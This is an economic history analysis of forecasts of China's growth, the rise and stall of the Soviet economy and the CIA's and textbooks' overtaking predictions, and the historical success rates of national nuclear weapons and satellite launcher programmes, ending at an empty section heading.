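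The study also found that slowdowns were more likely after especially fast growth and in countries with undervalued exchange rates. They were less likely where more people had secondary or higher education and where high-technology goods made up a larger share of exports. The study rates the education and export findings as the most reliable. Findings on other factors are less stable. The 2011 version treated China's high investment as making a slowdown less likely, but the 2013 update listed high investment as a risk.

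### China's growth and the forecasts

The simplest of Pritchett and Summers' forecasting equations comes from comparing countries' growth in the 1990s and the 2000s:

growth in the next decade = 0.023 + 0.205 × growth in the past decade.

China's output per person grew by 9.74% a year between 2000 and 2010. The equation therefore gives 0.023 + 0.205 × 0.0974 = 0.043, or 4.3% a year. Another version also includes a country's income, because poorer countries had recently been growing faster. It gives 5.0% a year for 2013 to 2023 and 3.3% for the following decade.

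China's output per person grew 5.7% a year between 2013 and 2023, from $7,198 to $12,484 at 2010 prices, according to FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for China*.

| Basis of the forecast | Growth per person, 2013–23 |
|---|---|
| Growth continues at its 2000–10 rate | 9.7% a year |
| Growth slows to 7%, a common view at the time | 7.0% |
| **Actual growth** | **5.7%** |
| Regression on past growth and income | 5.0% |
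| Regression on past growth only | 4.3% |
| Growth falls to the world average | 2.0% |

Extrapolation did worst, overestimating growth by 4 percentage points. At that rate, China would have been nearly 50% richer by 2023 than it was. The regression that included income came closest. The simplest regression was 1.4 points too low, no better than the common view that growth would slow to 7%, which was 1.3 points too high.

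More detailed forecasts also did well. In October 2013 the IMF expected growth per person to average about 6.5% between 2014 and 2018. Pritchett and Summers cited this forecast as one that assumed too little regression to the mean, but growth over those years averaged between 6.3% and 6.4%. Eichengreen and colleagues cite a study by Lee and Hong that projected the growth of capital, education and productivity separately and forecast total growth of 6.1% to 7.0% a year for 2011 to 2020. Actual growth was about 6.8% a year, based on FRED's per-person figures plus population growth of half a percent a year. Other forecasters were far too optimistic. For example, the base scenario of the Conference Board, an American research group, projected growth of 9.2% a year in the first half of that decade and 7.9% in the second.

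Pritchett and Summers' longest forecast, of 3.9% a year over the two decades to 2033, now looks too low. China's official figures show growth per person of 5.1% in 2025, according to TrendForce's *China* (2026), but growth would have to average only 1.4% from then until 2033 for the forecast to be right. If it averaged 3.5% instead, the twenty-year rate would be about 4.7%, well within one standard error (1.6 points) of the forecast.

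China also had a slowdown of the kind Eichengreen and colleagues describe. On FRED's figures, China met their two growth conditions in every year from 2008 to 2016. The largest drop was around 2011, when growth fell from 10.5% a year over the previous seven years to 6.6% over the next seven. That drop of nearly 4 percentage points was slightly bigger than the average in their study.

They were less successful at predicting when the slowdown would happen. In 2011 they calculated that China would reach the typical income for a slowdown between 2015 and 2017, or between 2021 and 2023 if measured by income relative to the United States. The sharpest slowdown came earlier than either, when China's income was between 18% and 28% of the American level, depending on the version of the data. The typical country in their study slowed at about two-thirds of the American level. China's fastest growth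 therefore ended much further from the frontier than Japan's, Singapore's or Taiwan's did. But with growth of 6.6%, China was still catching up quickly.

### Objections to forecasting from averages

Some economists argued that regression to the mean was the wrong way to think about China. In *Perisperity versus Asiaphoria*, Liu (2017) objects that Pritchett and Summers' correlations measure whether differences between countries persist, and are weak evidence of whether one country can keep growing fast. Liu argues that a developing country with a suitable strategy can outgrow rich ones for a long time by borrowing technology.

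A low average correlation is compatible with a few countries growing fast for a generation, as Taiwan did, at nearly 7% a year for 32 years. But a forecaster in 2013 had to judge how likely China was to remain such an exception, and the experience of other fast growers was a reasonable place to start. China's growth then fell by about 4 percentage points.

In 2014, Paul Hubbard, a doctoral student at the Australian National University, argued in East Asia Forum that a regression on past growth can't anticipate a change as large as China's turn to markets in the late 1970s. It would also miss how much room China still had to catch up. By Hubbard's account, Chinese income had only reached the American level of the late 1920s, and China's institutions were good enough to support about two-thirds of American productivity. Hubbard predicted that growth would not settle at 2% to 3% any time soon.

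So far Hubbard has been right. Between 2013 and 2024, growth per person fell below 5% only in 2020 and 2022, during the pandemic. The regressions were also more accurate when they accounted for how poor China was. But this doesn't support extrapolating China's earlier growth rate, since Hubbard also expected catch-up to continue at a slower pace. Pritchett and Summers forecast 5.0% growth for the first decade when they allowed for China's income, rather than an immediate fall to 2% or 3%.

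The historical record doesn't support another common argument, that very large countries are different because their growth doesn't depend on a single industry or city. Pritchett and Summers let the persistence of growth vary with country size, in a sample that excluded China and India, and found that growth was less persistent in larger countries. The resulting forecasts for China were 2.8% a year with size measured by total output and 3.3% with size measured by population. Both were much too low, and less accurate than the forecast that didn't adjust for size. No country in the sample was close to China's size, so the equation had to extrapolate far beyond its data.

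Rapid growth might also last longer than slow growth, and Pritchett and Summers found some support for this. Between 1980 and 2011, the persistence coefficient averaged 0.44 for countries growing faster than average and 0.07 for those growing more slowly. Using 0.44 for China gives a forecast of about 5%, which is closer to China's actual growth than the simplest equation's forecast.

Pritchett and Summers thought that China's politics made an abrupt stop in growth more likely. Where businesses depend more on connections to officials than on the law, a change of power can suddenly destroy investors' confidence. They cite 22 countries that made a large move towards democracy after a decade of above-average growth. Growth then slowed in 21 of them, and the median growth rate fell from 5.0% to 1.1%. Some of that slowdown is regression to the mean, because the comparison includes only countries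 that had been growing fast. With an average of 2% and a ρ of 0.3, one would expect a country growing at 5% to slow to 2.9% even without a transition. The transition itself might explain the remaining 1.8 points.

China has had no such transition, so its record can't test this argument. Pritchett and Summers also expected slowdowns in general to be sudden more often than gradual. China's was gradual, with growth per person falling from 7.1% in 2013 to 5.7% in 2019 without a crisis year.

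China is one country, so its results can't settle how well regression to the mean predicts growth elsewhere. The results also depend on official statistics. If those statistics overstated growth by 1.4 percentage points a year after 2013, the simplest equation's prediction would have been exactly right.

### China's position in 2026

Statistics Times' *China GDP per capita* (2026) gives the IMF's projections of Chinese output per person in 2025 as $13,806 at market exchange rates (15% of the American figure) and $29,191 in PPP terms (33%). If American growth is 2% a year, China is more than 90 years behind by the first measure and 56 years behind by the second. China has about four times as many people as America, so its total output compares much better, at about 63% of America's at market exchange rates and about a third more than America's in PPP terms.

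Whether China is still catching up also depends on the measure. Between 2021 and 2025, its output per person grew by about 20% after inflation, while America's grew by about 8%, so China gained more than 10% on the United States in real terms. In current dollars, China's output per person rose by only 7.6%, from $12,887 to $13,862, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for China*. America's rose by more than 8% in current dollars, since that measure includes inflation, so China fell further behind at market exchange rates.

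China's weak figures in dollar terms help explain why the World Bank still classed it as an upper-middle-income country in July 2026, just short of the high-income line.

The IMF expects China's growth to slow further. In its October 2026 outlook, it forecasts growth of 4.5% in 2026 and 4.0% in 2027, The New Indian Express reports. China's target for 2026, 4.5% to 5.0%, is the lowest in decades. The IMF forecasts US growth of 2.3% in both years, according to Geng and Liu's *IMF上调2026年世界经济增长预期至3.1%* (2026). China would therefore grow faster than the United States by 2.2 percentage points in 2026 and 1.7 in 2027. In an earlier projection, reported in Statistics Times' *GDP Growth of China* (2026), the IMF expected Chinese growth to fall to 3.4% by 2030.

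The Star's *IMF cuts China 2026 economic growth forecast to 4.4%* (2026) lists the reasons the IMF gave in April for slower growth: a long housing slump, a shrinking labour force, falling returns on investment and slower productivity growth. Falling returns and slower productivity growth are to be expected after decades of heavy investment and borrowed technology. But exports and high-technology industries are still growing strongly, so weak growth in the whole economy needn't mean weak growth in the industries closest to the frontier.

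If China's output per person keeps growing 2 points a year faster than America's, it will reach half the American level in PPP terms in about 21 years and match it in about 56. China's total output at market exchange rates could match America's much sooner, in about 27 years if it grows 1.7 points a year faster and relative prices and the exchange rate don't change.

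## The Soviet economy from 1928 to 1991

The Soviet Union gained on the United States for decades and then fell back. Stalin launched the first Five Year Plan in 1928 to catch up with and overtake the advanced capitalist countries. By the mid-1970s, Soviet income per person had risen from a fifth of the American level to nearly two-fifths. That share then slipped for fifteen years and collapsed along with the Soviet state.

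### How far the Soviet Union caught up

*Economic Growth and Slowdown* (Harrison, 2002) presents estimates by the economist Angus Maddison, who based them on CIA work. The lags in the table assume that American income grows by 2% a year.

| Year | Share of US income per person | Lag behind the US | Share of Western European income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 20% | 80 years | 32% |
| 1948 | 26% | 67 years | 54% |
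| 1964 | 35% | 52 years | 49% |
| 1970 | 37% | 50 years | 50% |
| 1975 (peak) | 38% | 48 years | 48% |
| 1990 | 31% | 59 years | 40% |
| 1992 | 22% | 76 years | 27% |

The Soviet Union had nearly stopped gaining on the United States well before 1973, the year Harrison gives for the end of catch-up. Soviet income per person was 35% of the American level in 1960 and 36% in 1973. It grew by 3.4% a year between those dates, but American income grew almost as fast. Compared with Western Europe, which was also recovering from the war, the Soviet Union made no lasting gain after 1948.

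Some of the rapid growth of the 1950s was also recovery from the war. Soviet output passed its pre-war level by the end of the 1940s, but Harrison calculates that it didn't return to its pre-war trend until the 1970s. Soviet leaders and many outsiders took the growth of the 1950s as normal for a planned economy, although part of it was bound to fade once the recovery was complete.

The collapse was separate from the stall. Income per person was still growing slowly in the 1980s, then fell by about a third between 1989 and 1992. Harrison argues that a collapse was not inevitable when Brezhnev, the Soviet leader since 1964, died in 1982. The budget deficit was small, nearly everyone had a job, and the slowdown stopped for a while in 1983.

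### How much of the catch-up was measurement

Official Soviet statistics show much faster growth than Maddison's. Soviet factories had to meet targets for the value of their output, which was easier if they introduced "new" products at higher prices. Grigorii Khanin, a Russian economist who distrusted the official figures, made his own estimates, which were close to the CIA's.

| Average annual growth of total output | Official | Khanin | CIA |
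|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 10.2% | 7.2% | 5.2% |
| 1960–70 | 7.1% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1970–80 | 4.9% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 1980–87 | 3.4% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| **Output in 1987 as a multiple of 1950** | **10.7** | **4.0** | **3.9** |

The official figures and Khanin's leave out many services, so they don't measure quite the same thing as the CIA's. But the gap is still very large. If the Soviet Union had started from Maddison's level in 1950 and grown at the official rate, its income per person would have been about 90% of the American level by 1987, compared with Maddison's figure of 33%.

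All three series show growth slowing decade by decade. Economists disagree much more about how large the Soviet economy was. Harrison lists estimates of Soviet income per person in the 1980s ranging from 12% to 57% of the American level. The CIA had two figures for 1989, 57% at dollar prices and 34% at rouble prices. Countries tend to produce more of what is cheap for them to make, so each country's output looks larger at the other's prices. The World Bank economist Yuri Dikhanov points out that the choice of prices can affect such comparisons considerably more than misreporting or hidden military spending.

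Estimates can differ widely even between editions of the same source. One edition of the Penn World Table, a standard academic dataset, put Soviet income per person in 1985 at 50% of the American level, and a later edition put it at 30%. That revision is larger than the gain in Maddison's series between 1929 and 1975. FPRI's *Assessing Sustainability of Command Economies and Totalitarian Regimes* (2018) warns that complex quantitative methods can make results look precise and objective when the underlying data are poor.

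In *Measuring the Performance of a Communist Command Economy*, Maddison (1998) thought the CIA's work had considerable merit, particularly on growth rates. We can therefore be fairly confident that the Soviet Union caught up for a time and then stalled, but much less confident about how much of the gap it closed.

### How the Soviet economy grew

In 1928 the Soviet Union had few machines and a large rural population without enough productive work. Farm workers who moved into industry could produce much more if they had machines to use. *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* (Allen, 2001) examines how the government supplied the machines and the jobs.

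The government raised investment from 8% of output in 1928 to over 20% in the mid-1930s. It also raised the share of new machinery and construction that went back into the industries making machinery and building materials, from 7% in the 1920s to 23% by the mid-1930s. Steel mills and machine works supplied the equipment for more steel mills and machine works, so the capital stock grew faster and faster.

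The state set output targets for factories and lent them whatever they needed to meet those targets. Economists call this a soft budget constraint, because a factory could lose money without having to close. A profit-seeking firm stops hiring when an extra worker adds less to its revenue than the wage. Soviet managers kept hiring past that point, which was wasteful for the factory but useful in a country with many underemployed people.

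Stalin also forced peasants into collective farms, which had to deliver food at low prices. Low farm incomes, deportations and terror drove people into the towns. Famine followed in 1932 and 1933.

Allen used a simulation to estimate how much each policy added to the non-farm capital stock, which was 136 billion roubles in 1928. With the old investment pattern and profit-seeking firms, it would have reached 163 billion by 1939. Shifting investment towards heavy industry raises the estimate to 259 billion, and adding soft budgets raises it to 318 billion. Collectivisation adds another 8%, bringing it to 344 billion, almost exactly the actual figure. These results depend on Allen's model of how a freer economy would have behaved, but they suggest that collectivisation, the most brutal of the policies, contributed little to growth.

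Foreign technology helped as well. *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance during the Cold War* (Trachtenberg, 2014) describes a view common among Western specialists by the late 1960s that the Soviet Union had already imported the simpler foreign technologies and would find the rest harder to copy. The economist Joseph Berliner explained in 1973 that technology spreads through publications, products and people, and that people are the most effective. The Soviet Union relied most on publications and least on people.

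Soviet output grew by more than 5% a year from 1928 to 1970, excluding the 1940s. Allen finds that, of the countries with similar incomes in 1928, only Japan did better. Soviet capital grew by 8% to 9.5% a year and total factor productivity by 1.5% to 1.7%. Allen notes that the sources of this growth look much like those of South Korea and Taiwan during their booms. A forecaster in 1970 could not have told from growth accounting alone which of these economies was about to stall.

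### Too much capital for too few workers

By the 1970s the Soviet Union had run short of spare labour. The share of first-shift jobs that factories couldn't fill rose from 1% in 1960 to 12% in 1985. Abram Bergson, the leading American specialist on the Soviet economy, saw that it would be hard to make up for this with investment. If a country invests a constant share of its output, its capital stock eventually grows no faster than its output. To keep capital growing at 8% while output grew at 5%, the Soviet Union had to keep investing a larger share of its output, which left a smaller share for consumers.

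Growth fell from 5.2% a year in the 1960s to 2.0% in the first half of the 1980s. In the growth accounts that Allen uses, slower growth of labour, capital and land explains 1.2 points of that drop. Total factor productivity growth, which fell from 1.5% a year to −0.5%, explains the other 2.0 points. But the standard method assumes that capital can replace labour fairly easily. If it can't, the calculation counts diminishing returns to capital as a fall in productivity.

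Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how readily producers can replace labour with capital. When the elasticity is 1, as the standard method assumes, an extra 1% of capital always adds the same percentage to output. When it is below 1, each further 1% of capital adds a smaller percentage. In the extreme case of zero, a factory with one driver gets nothing from a second truck.

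The American economist Martin Weitzman estimated in 1970 that the Soviet elasticity was only about 0.4. Weitzman's production function, as Allen gives it, is

Y = A [h K^(−p) + (1 − h) L^(−p)]^(−1/p),

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. Weitzman's estimates were h = 0.639 and p = 1.481, and the elasticity is 1/(1 + p) = 0.403. The table holds technology and labour constant, sets output and capital to 1 at the start, and then doubles capital three times. The last column uses an elasticity of 1 with the same weight on capital.

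| Capital per worker | Output per worker, elasticity 0.4 | Output per worker, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.43 (up 43%) | 1.56 (up 56%) |
| 4 | 1.73 (up 21%) | 2.43 (up 56%) |
| 8 | 1.89 (up 9%) | 3.78 (up 56%) |

With the low elasticity, output per worker can never reach twice its starting level, however much the country invests. Soviet capital per worker was doubling about every eleven or twelve years in the 1960s, so an economy's gains could go from large to small within a generation without any decline in its technology or management. Allen put Weitzman's function into a simple growth model, and the model's figure for output per person in 1989 was within 10% of the actual one.

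Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, supported Weitzman's explanation with newer data. They found that, after accounting for investment and education, Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world. Total factor productivity had grown at a roughly constant rate, and the Soviet Union had relied on capital no more than Japan or South Korea. They concluded that a low elasticity of substitution between capital and labor had made diminishing returns unusually severe.

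Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, then found an error in their equation, which made the level of technology jump at the start of each decade instead of letting technology's growth rate change. Saul (2017) reports in *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?* that correcting this raises the estimated elasticity from 0.37 to 0.75. In the corrected estimates, technical progress falls from 2.9% a year in the 1950s to slightly below zero in the 1980s, but the margins of error are much wider.

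*Reply to Brendan Beare* (Easterly and Fischer, 2008) accepted the criticism but still found a low elasticity with a modified model. *Productivity versus elasticity* (Nakamura, 2015) used different methods and found both an elasticity of about 0.25 and slowing productivity growth. Soviet capital per worker rose almost continuously after the war, which makes it hard to distinguish diminishing returns from slower technical progress in the data. Of the claims in this exchange, the claim that productivity growth stayed steady has the weakest support.

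### Wasted investment, weak incentives and the arms race

Japan is a problem for Weitzman's explanation. In 1950 it was poorer than the Soviet Union and invested less of its output. By 1989 both countries invested more than a third of output, but Japanese income per person was two and a half times the Soviet level. Estimates for Japan and other rich economies put the elasticity of substitution at 1 or more, and it isn't obvious why Soviet machines should have been so much worse at replacing workers.

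Allen argues that bad investment made the Soviet elasticity of substitution look lower than it was. Economists who estimate a production function assume that firms choose efficient combinations of capital and labour. If planners invest heavily in projects that produce very little, the statistics show capital rising without much extra output, just as they would if capital were a poor substitute for labour.

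The steel industry is Allen's main example. In the 1960s and 1970s, large plants on new sites raised output efficiently. Planners then moved money into modernising old, cramped works, where adding capacity cost 55% more. Between 1975 and 1985, the capital stock in iron and steel grew by 55% and employment by 9%, but output grew by only 10%. In coal, capital grew by 62% and output by 4%, as mining moved to remote deposits in Siberia. Japan had few minerals and bought them wherever they were cheapest, while Soviet planners kept paying more for domestic supplies because they wanted to be self-sufficient.

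Many specialists put more weight on incentives. Institutes separate from the factories did most Soviet research, often with little idea of what the factories needed. Managers earned bonuses for meeting output targets, and they risked missing those targets if they interrupted production to introduce a new product or process. Managers who beat a target could also expect a higher one the next year, so they hid spare capacity.

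The Shchekino chemical works shows how hard this was to change. In 1967 the government let the factory cut staff and share the saved wages among the remaining workers. Within three years it cut its workforce by about 15% and more than doubled output per worker. Officials then kept changing the rules and taking back the savings. Morale fell, and by the early 1980s the plant was failing, according to Harrison.

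Easterly and Fischer doubt that incentives can explain the timing, because Soviet institutions didn't change much around 1970. But the same institutions may have suited an earlier stage better. Planners can order more steel more easily than they can organise an economy with a vast range of products. Weak incentives to innovate also matter more once a country has copied the easier technologies. As early as 1962, Gregory Grossman, an economist at Berkeley, argued that the lack of markets was coming into conflict with the needs of a complex modern economy.

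Military spending is a weaker explanation of the slowdown. The CIA eventually estimated that it rose from 12% of output in the late 1960s to 16% in the early 1980s. Allen calculates that putting the whole increase into investment would have raised the investment rate only from 36% to 40%. Easterly and Fischer found some evidence that military spending contributed modestly to the decline. It also explains the early slowdown poorly, because a 1970 CIA document shows that it fell from about 15% of output during the Korean War to about 9% in 1960.

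Allen suggests that the arms race did more harm by taking scientists and engineers away from civilian industry. If this loss caused the whole fall in productivity growth, it would explain more than half of the slowdown. That is an upper limit, since wasted investment and weak incentives would also have reduced measured productivity.

### Forecasts of Soviet overtaking

The most famous forecasts appeared in Paul Samuelson's *Economics*, a leading American textbook. The 1961 edition put total Soviet output at about half the American level and growing faster, according to Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010). Samuelson projected that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States as early as 1984 or as late as 1997. The 1980 edition moved those dates to 2002 and 2012, which were still 22 to 32 years away.

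The Soviet economy had to grow about 2.9 percentage points a year faster than America's to go from half of American output in 1960 to all of it by 1984, or about 1.9 points faster to get there by 1997. By 1980, it would have reached 89% of American output on the faster path and 73% on the slower one. Levy and Peart (2011), in *Soviet growth and American textbooks*, found that textbooks reported the same ratio for two decades while describing the Soviet economy as growing faster. Campbell McConnell's textbook, a rival of Samuelson's, put Soviet output at half the American level in 1963 and still did in its 1990 edition, according to a passage reprinted in Consulting by RPM's *Samuelson Et Al. Goofed on Soviet Union Because of Their Models* (2010).

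Levy and Peart attribute the optimism about Soviet growth partly to an assumption that the Soviet economy was efficient and a lack of attention to its institutions. The economist Brad DeLong, quoted in Bet On It's *The Solow Model and Soviet Growth Optimism*, is more sympathetic. In his account, forecasters could accept that central planning was inefficient and still assume that the proportional gap in efficiency would not widen. Higher Soviet investment would then raise Soviet output relative to America's.

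Even on those assumptions, higher investment raises growth only temporarily. In the standard growth model, with capital's weight at one third, a country that doubles its investment rate eventually produces about 41% more per worker than it otherwise would. That would raise an economy from half the American level of output per worker to about 71%. To overtake the United States, the Soviet Union would have needed to much more than double its investment rate, or to have faster growth in productivity or its labour force.

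The CIA made a similar mistake in the 1950s but corrected it sooner. Its director, Allen Dulles, warned in 1959 that if Soviet industry kept growing at 8% or 9% a year, as forecast, the gap with America would be "dangerously narrowed" by 1970. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev promised to overtake America in production per person by about then. In June 1960 the New York Times reported a CIA forecast that Soviet output would grow by 80% in the next decade. The agency later estimated that it had grown by about 60%.

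In January 1964 the CIA reported that Soviet growth had fallen below 2.5% in each of the previous two years, and President Johnson sent a delegation to brief America's European allies. According to *Watching the Bear*, the CIA's history of its own analysis, the news did much to ease fears of being overtaken by the Soviet Union. In 1977 the agency predicted a further slowdown. Many academic specialists thought its forecast of 2% growth was too pessimistic, but it later estimated that growth from 1976 to 1985 had been just under 2% a year.

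Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the CIA's best-known critic, accused it of misleading presidents for thirty years about the size and growth of the Soviet economy. He said the agency had estimated the economy at about three times its real size. Trachtenberg thinks the CIA may well have overestimated the economy's size, but finds the evidence for an error that large "quite weak". The accusation is less fair on growth, because in 1984 the CIA estimated that total Soviet output had already fallen from 58% of the American level in 1975 to 55%.

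The CIA also lowered its estimates of past Soviet growth. It put growth in the early 1950s at 6.8% a year in its 1967 estimate, 5.5% in its 1982 estimate and 4.9% in its 1990 estimate. Anyone who had projected growth from the 1967 figures would have started from a rate nearly 2 percentage points too high.

### Krugman's comparison with East Asia

In 1994 the American economist Paul Krugman used the Soviet Union to question the East Asian "miracle". In Harrison's summary, Krugman argued that both regions had grown by investing heavily and putting more people to work, with little growth in total factor productivity, and that diminishing returns had ended rapid Soviet growth and would eventually do the same in East Asia.

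Singapore is a good test of Krugman's argument. Its growth rate nearly halved after 1980, when its output per person was about 60% of the American level. The slowdown fits the argument, although most of it came before he published it in 1994. But Singapore kept catching up, and by 2024 its output per person had passed the American level at market exchange rates. Its income per person, which excludes profits earned by foreign owners, was still somewhat lower. Soviet output per person had peaked at 38% of the American level in PPP terms.

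The data already showed signs that the Soviet and East Asian economies differed. Harrison compares the Soviet Union with seven East Asian economies: Singapore, Hong Kong, South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Between 1973 and 1987 the Soviet Union invested 39% of its output, and its income per person grew by 1.0% a year. The East Asian economies invested an average of 25% and grew by 5.1%. Their imports and exports averaged 126% of output, compared with 14% in the Soviet Union. Small economies generally trade more, but trade also gave East Asian firms foreign competitors and better access to foreign technology.

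Krugman was right that growth driven by investment slows down. Forecasters could have predicted a slowdown from regression to the mean alone, without comparing East Asia to the Soviet Union. The comparison was less useful for predicting how far East Asia would catch up. By 2024 four of the seven economies were high-income, while Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia were not.

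## State technology programmes: nuclear weapons, space flight and Soviet computers

Soviet income stalled at less than two-fifths of the American level, but the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did and launched the world's first satellite. A government can sometimes reach the frontier in one technology by concentrating money and scientists on it, even while the rest of its economy stays far behind. The best evidence on how often this works comes from nuclear weapons, because researchers have tried to list every attempt to build them.

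### How many nuclear weapons programmes succeeded

Researchers usually distinguish between considering, pursuing and possessing nuclear weapons. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024) defines a country as considering them when its leaders explore the idea without launching a dedicated programme. A country is pursuing them when it has an active programme to acquire weapons, or to be able to build them at short notice. It possesses them when it has a nuclear device that it can deliver, even if it has not tested one. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine don't count as possessors because they never had operational control of the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

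Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that launched one (16 in another summary of the paper) and 10 that acquired deliverable weapons. So just over half of the countries that explored a programme launched one, and nearly three-fifths of those acquired deliverable weapons, or about a third of the original 31.

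Other counts are similar. According to MIT News, Vipin Narang's book *Seeking the Bomb* counts 29 countries that made some effort towards nuclear weapons and 19 that tried to build them. Jo and Gartzke (2006), in the codebook for *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, list 21 states with programmes, nine of which had acquired weapons when they wrote. North Korea has since become the tenth. Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, counts 17 dedicated projects, starting from a list by the political scientists Sonali Singh and Christopher Way.

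| Count | Explored | Launched a programme | Acquired weapons | Success rate of programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleek | 31 | 17 | 10 | 59% |
| Narang | 29 | 19 | 10 | 53% |
| Jo and Gartzke, plus North Korea's success | Not counted | 21 | 10 | 48% |
| Hymans | Not counted | 17 | 10 | 59% |

The counts agree on the number of successes but differ on the failures. Jo and Gartzke include Argentina, with a programme from 1976 to 1990, but Hymans studied the Argentine case and concluded that there had never been a weapons project. Hymans includes Libya and Syria, which Jo and Gartzke leave out. Programmes abandoned early may leave little evidence and are easier to miss than those that tested a bomb, so the true success rate is more likely to be below these figures than above them. Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, put the number of unsuccessful programmes at more than a dozen,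 which would mean a success rate of at most 43%.

### Slower programmes after 1970

Hymans found that later nuclear weapons programmes succeeded less often and more slowly than earlier ones, even though the science of the bomb is no longer secret. All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, compared with three of the ten that began later. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling had predicted that within ten or fifteen years even comparatively non-industrial countries would have little difficulty building a bomb.

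| Projects begun | Succeeded (years taken) | Abandoned (years before stopping) |
|---|---|---|
| 1942–64 | United States 3, Soviet Union 4, Britain 6, France 6, China 9, India 10, Israel 15 | None |
| 1970–2001 | South Africa 5, Pakistan 18, North Korea 29 | Syria 6, South Korea 8, Iraq 9, Brazil 12, Yugoslavia 13, Libya 33 |

The tenth late project is Iran's, which Hymans treated as undecided. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites in June 2025, about forty years after the start date Hymans gives.

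Successful nuclear weapons projects took about seven years on average before 1970 and about 17 afterwards. But the later average comes from only three countries, and one of them, South Africa, was faster than five of the seven early ones. The averages also depend on what counts as success. Hymans dates India's success to 1974, when it exploded a nuclear device. Jo and Gartzke date it to 1988, when India had components ready for quick assembly, which lengthens its project from ten years to 24. Using Jo and Gartzke's dates wherever they give them, the averages are about 10 years before 1970 and 17 afterwards.

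The fall in the success rate is less certain than Hymans's figures suggest. Jo and Gartzke's list includes five states that started before 1970 and gave up: Germany, Japan, Sweden, Yugoslavia and Taiwan. On their list, 7 of the 12 states that started before 1970 succeeded (58%), compared with 3 of the 9 that started later (33%). With so few cases, this difference could easily be due to chance. There is good evidence that building a bomb did not become easy, but the evidence that it became harder is weaker.

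In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans blames bad management for the slowdown. The early programmes gave scientists and engineers considerable freedom to run their own work, even under Stalin. Many later programmes were in states where the ruler could overrule experts at will and reward loyalty over competence. Libya bought a complete kit for a uranium enrichment plant on the black market, but when it gave up its programme in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. Iraq spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced no highly enriched uranium.

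The states that failed had higher average incomes at the start than those that succeeded, so money doesn't explain the difference. Inexperience doesn't explain it either, because most of the later states had already run a research reactor for years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is a more plausible explanation. Hymans replies that its inspections were feeble until the early 1990s, when the slowdown was already well under way, and that the treaty doesn't explain why states that ignored it also did badly.

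China is harder to fit into this account. It was poor and under Mao's personal rule, yet it tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after starting and three years ahead of schedule. Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and protected its experts from political interference. He may well be right, but it is easy to find good management once a project is known to have succeeded. A forecaster would need some way to recognise such a manager before the outcome is known.

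### Giving up by choice and failing to build a bomb

A state may abandon a nuclear weapons programme because it can't build the weapon or because it has decided it doesn't want one. Jo and Gartzke list ten abandoned programmes, and adding Libya's and Syria's makes twelve. These programmes ended in different ways.

| Main reason for ending | Countries |
|---|---|
| Defeat in the Second World War | Germany, Japan |
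| Political decision, often under foreign pressure | Sweden, Taiwan, South Korea, Argentina, Brazil, Romania |
| War or air strike | Iraq, Syria |
| Abandonment after little technical progress | Yugoslavia, Libya |

South Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 after the United States guaranteed its protection. Taiwan dismantled its reprocessing facilities in 1976 under foreign pressure. Argentina and Brazil, which had been watching each other, ended their programmes together in 1990. Romania's programme ended after its dictator fell. None of these cases is evidence that the country was incapable of building a bomb.

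Debs and Monteiro argue that security explains most such decisions. A state wants nuclear weapons only if the gain in security would justify the cost of the programme. It can finish the programme only if no enemy can credibly threaten to attack first. Weak states have the most to gain from a bomb but are the easiest to attack. A powerful ally can remove the need for a bomb by offering protection, and can threaten to withdraw that protection if the programme continues. Mehta's *Delaying Doomsday* finds that states are most likely to give up their programmes when others combine the threat of sanctions with rewards that let them save face.

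Secrecy seldom overcomes these obstacles. In Narang's classification, states without a superpower's tacit support have to hide their programmes, and most get caught. South Africa is the only one that kept its programme hidden until it had a weapon, and it later dismantled its arsenal.

If we leave out the programmes that ended in world war or by political decision, and Syria's, which Israel bombed in 2007, ten programmes succeeded and three (Iraq's, Libya's and Yugoslavia's) show good evidence of technical failure. The success rate is then 77%, compared with 45% (10 of 22) when all twelve abandoned programmes count as failures. The higher figure is closer to the chance that a state can build a bomb if it keeps trying and nobody stops it. It is still somewhat too high, because leaders find it easier to give up a programme that is going badly. Yugoslavia's scientists, for example, had been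 leaving for better jobs in the West for years before the government ended its second attempt in 1987.

### Satellite launchers

Between 1957 and 2022, eleven countries put a satellite into orbit on their own rockets: the Soviet Union, the United States, France, Japan, China, Britain, India, Israel, Iran, North Korea and South Korea. Brazil tried and failed. It lost rockets in flight in 1997 and 1999, and a third exploded on the launch pad in 2003, killing 21 people. The government eventually cancelled the project.

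Eleven of the twelve countries that attempted a launch therefore succeeded (92%). At least three others, Iraq, South Africa and Spain, worked on a launcher but stopped before attempting a launch. Including them lowers the rate to 73%, and a thorough search for abandoned projects would probably lower it further.

Several of the eleven succeeded only after repeated failures. Japan failed four times between 1966 and 1969 before it reached orbit in 1970, and North Korea failed at least three times before it first did so in 2012. Britain had already cancelled its launcher when the rocket put a satellite into orbit in October 1971, and it has not launched another satellite on a rocket of its own design.

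These successes are not independent of the nuclear ones. Eight of the eleven countries also built nuclear weapons, and many early launchers were converted missiles. A state with strong military reasons to develop one technology often had reasons to develop the other.

### The Soviet bomb, the first satellite and the moon

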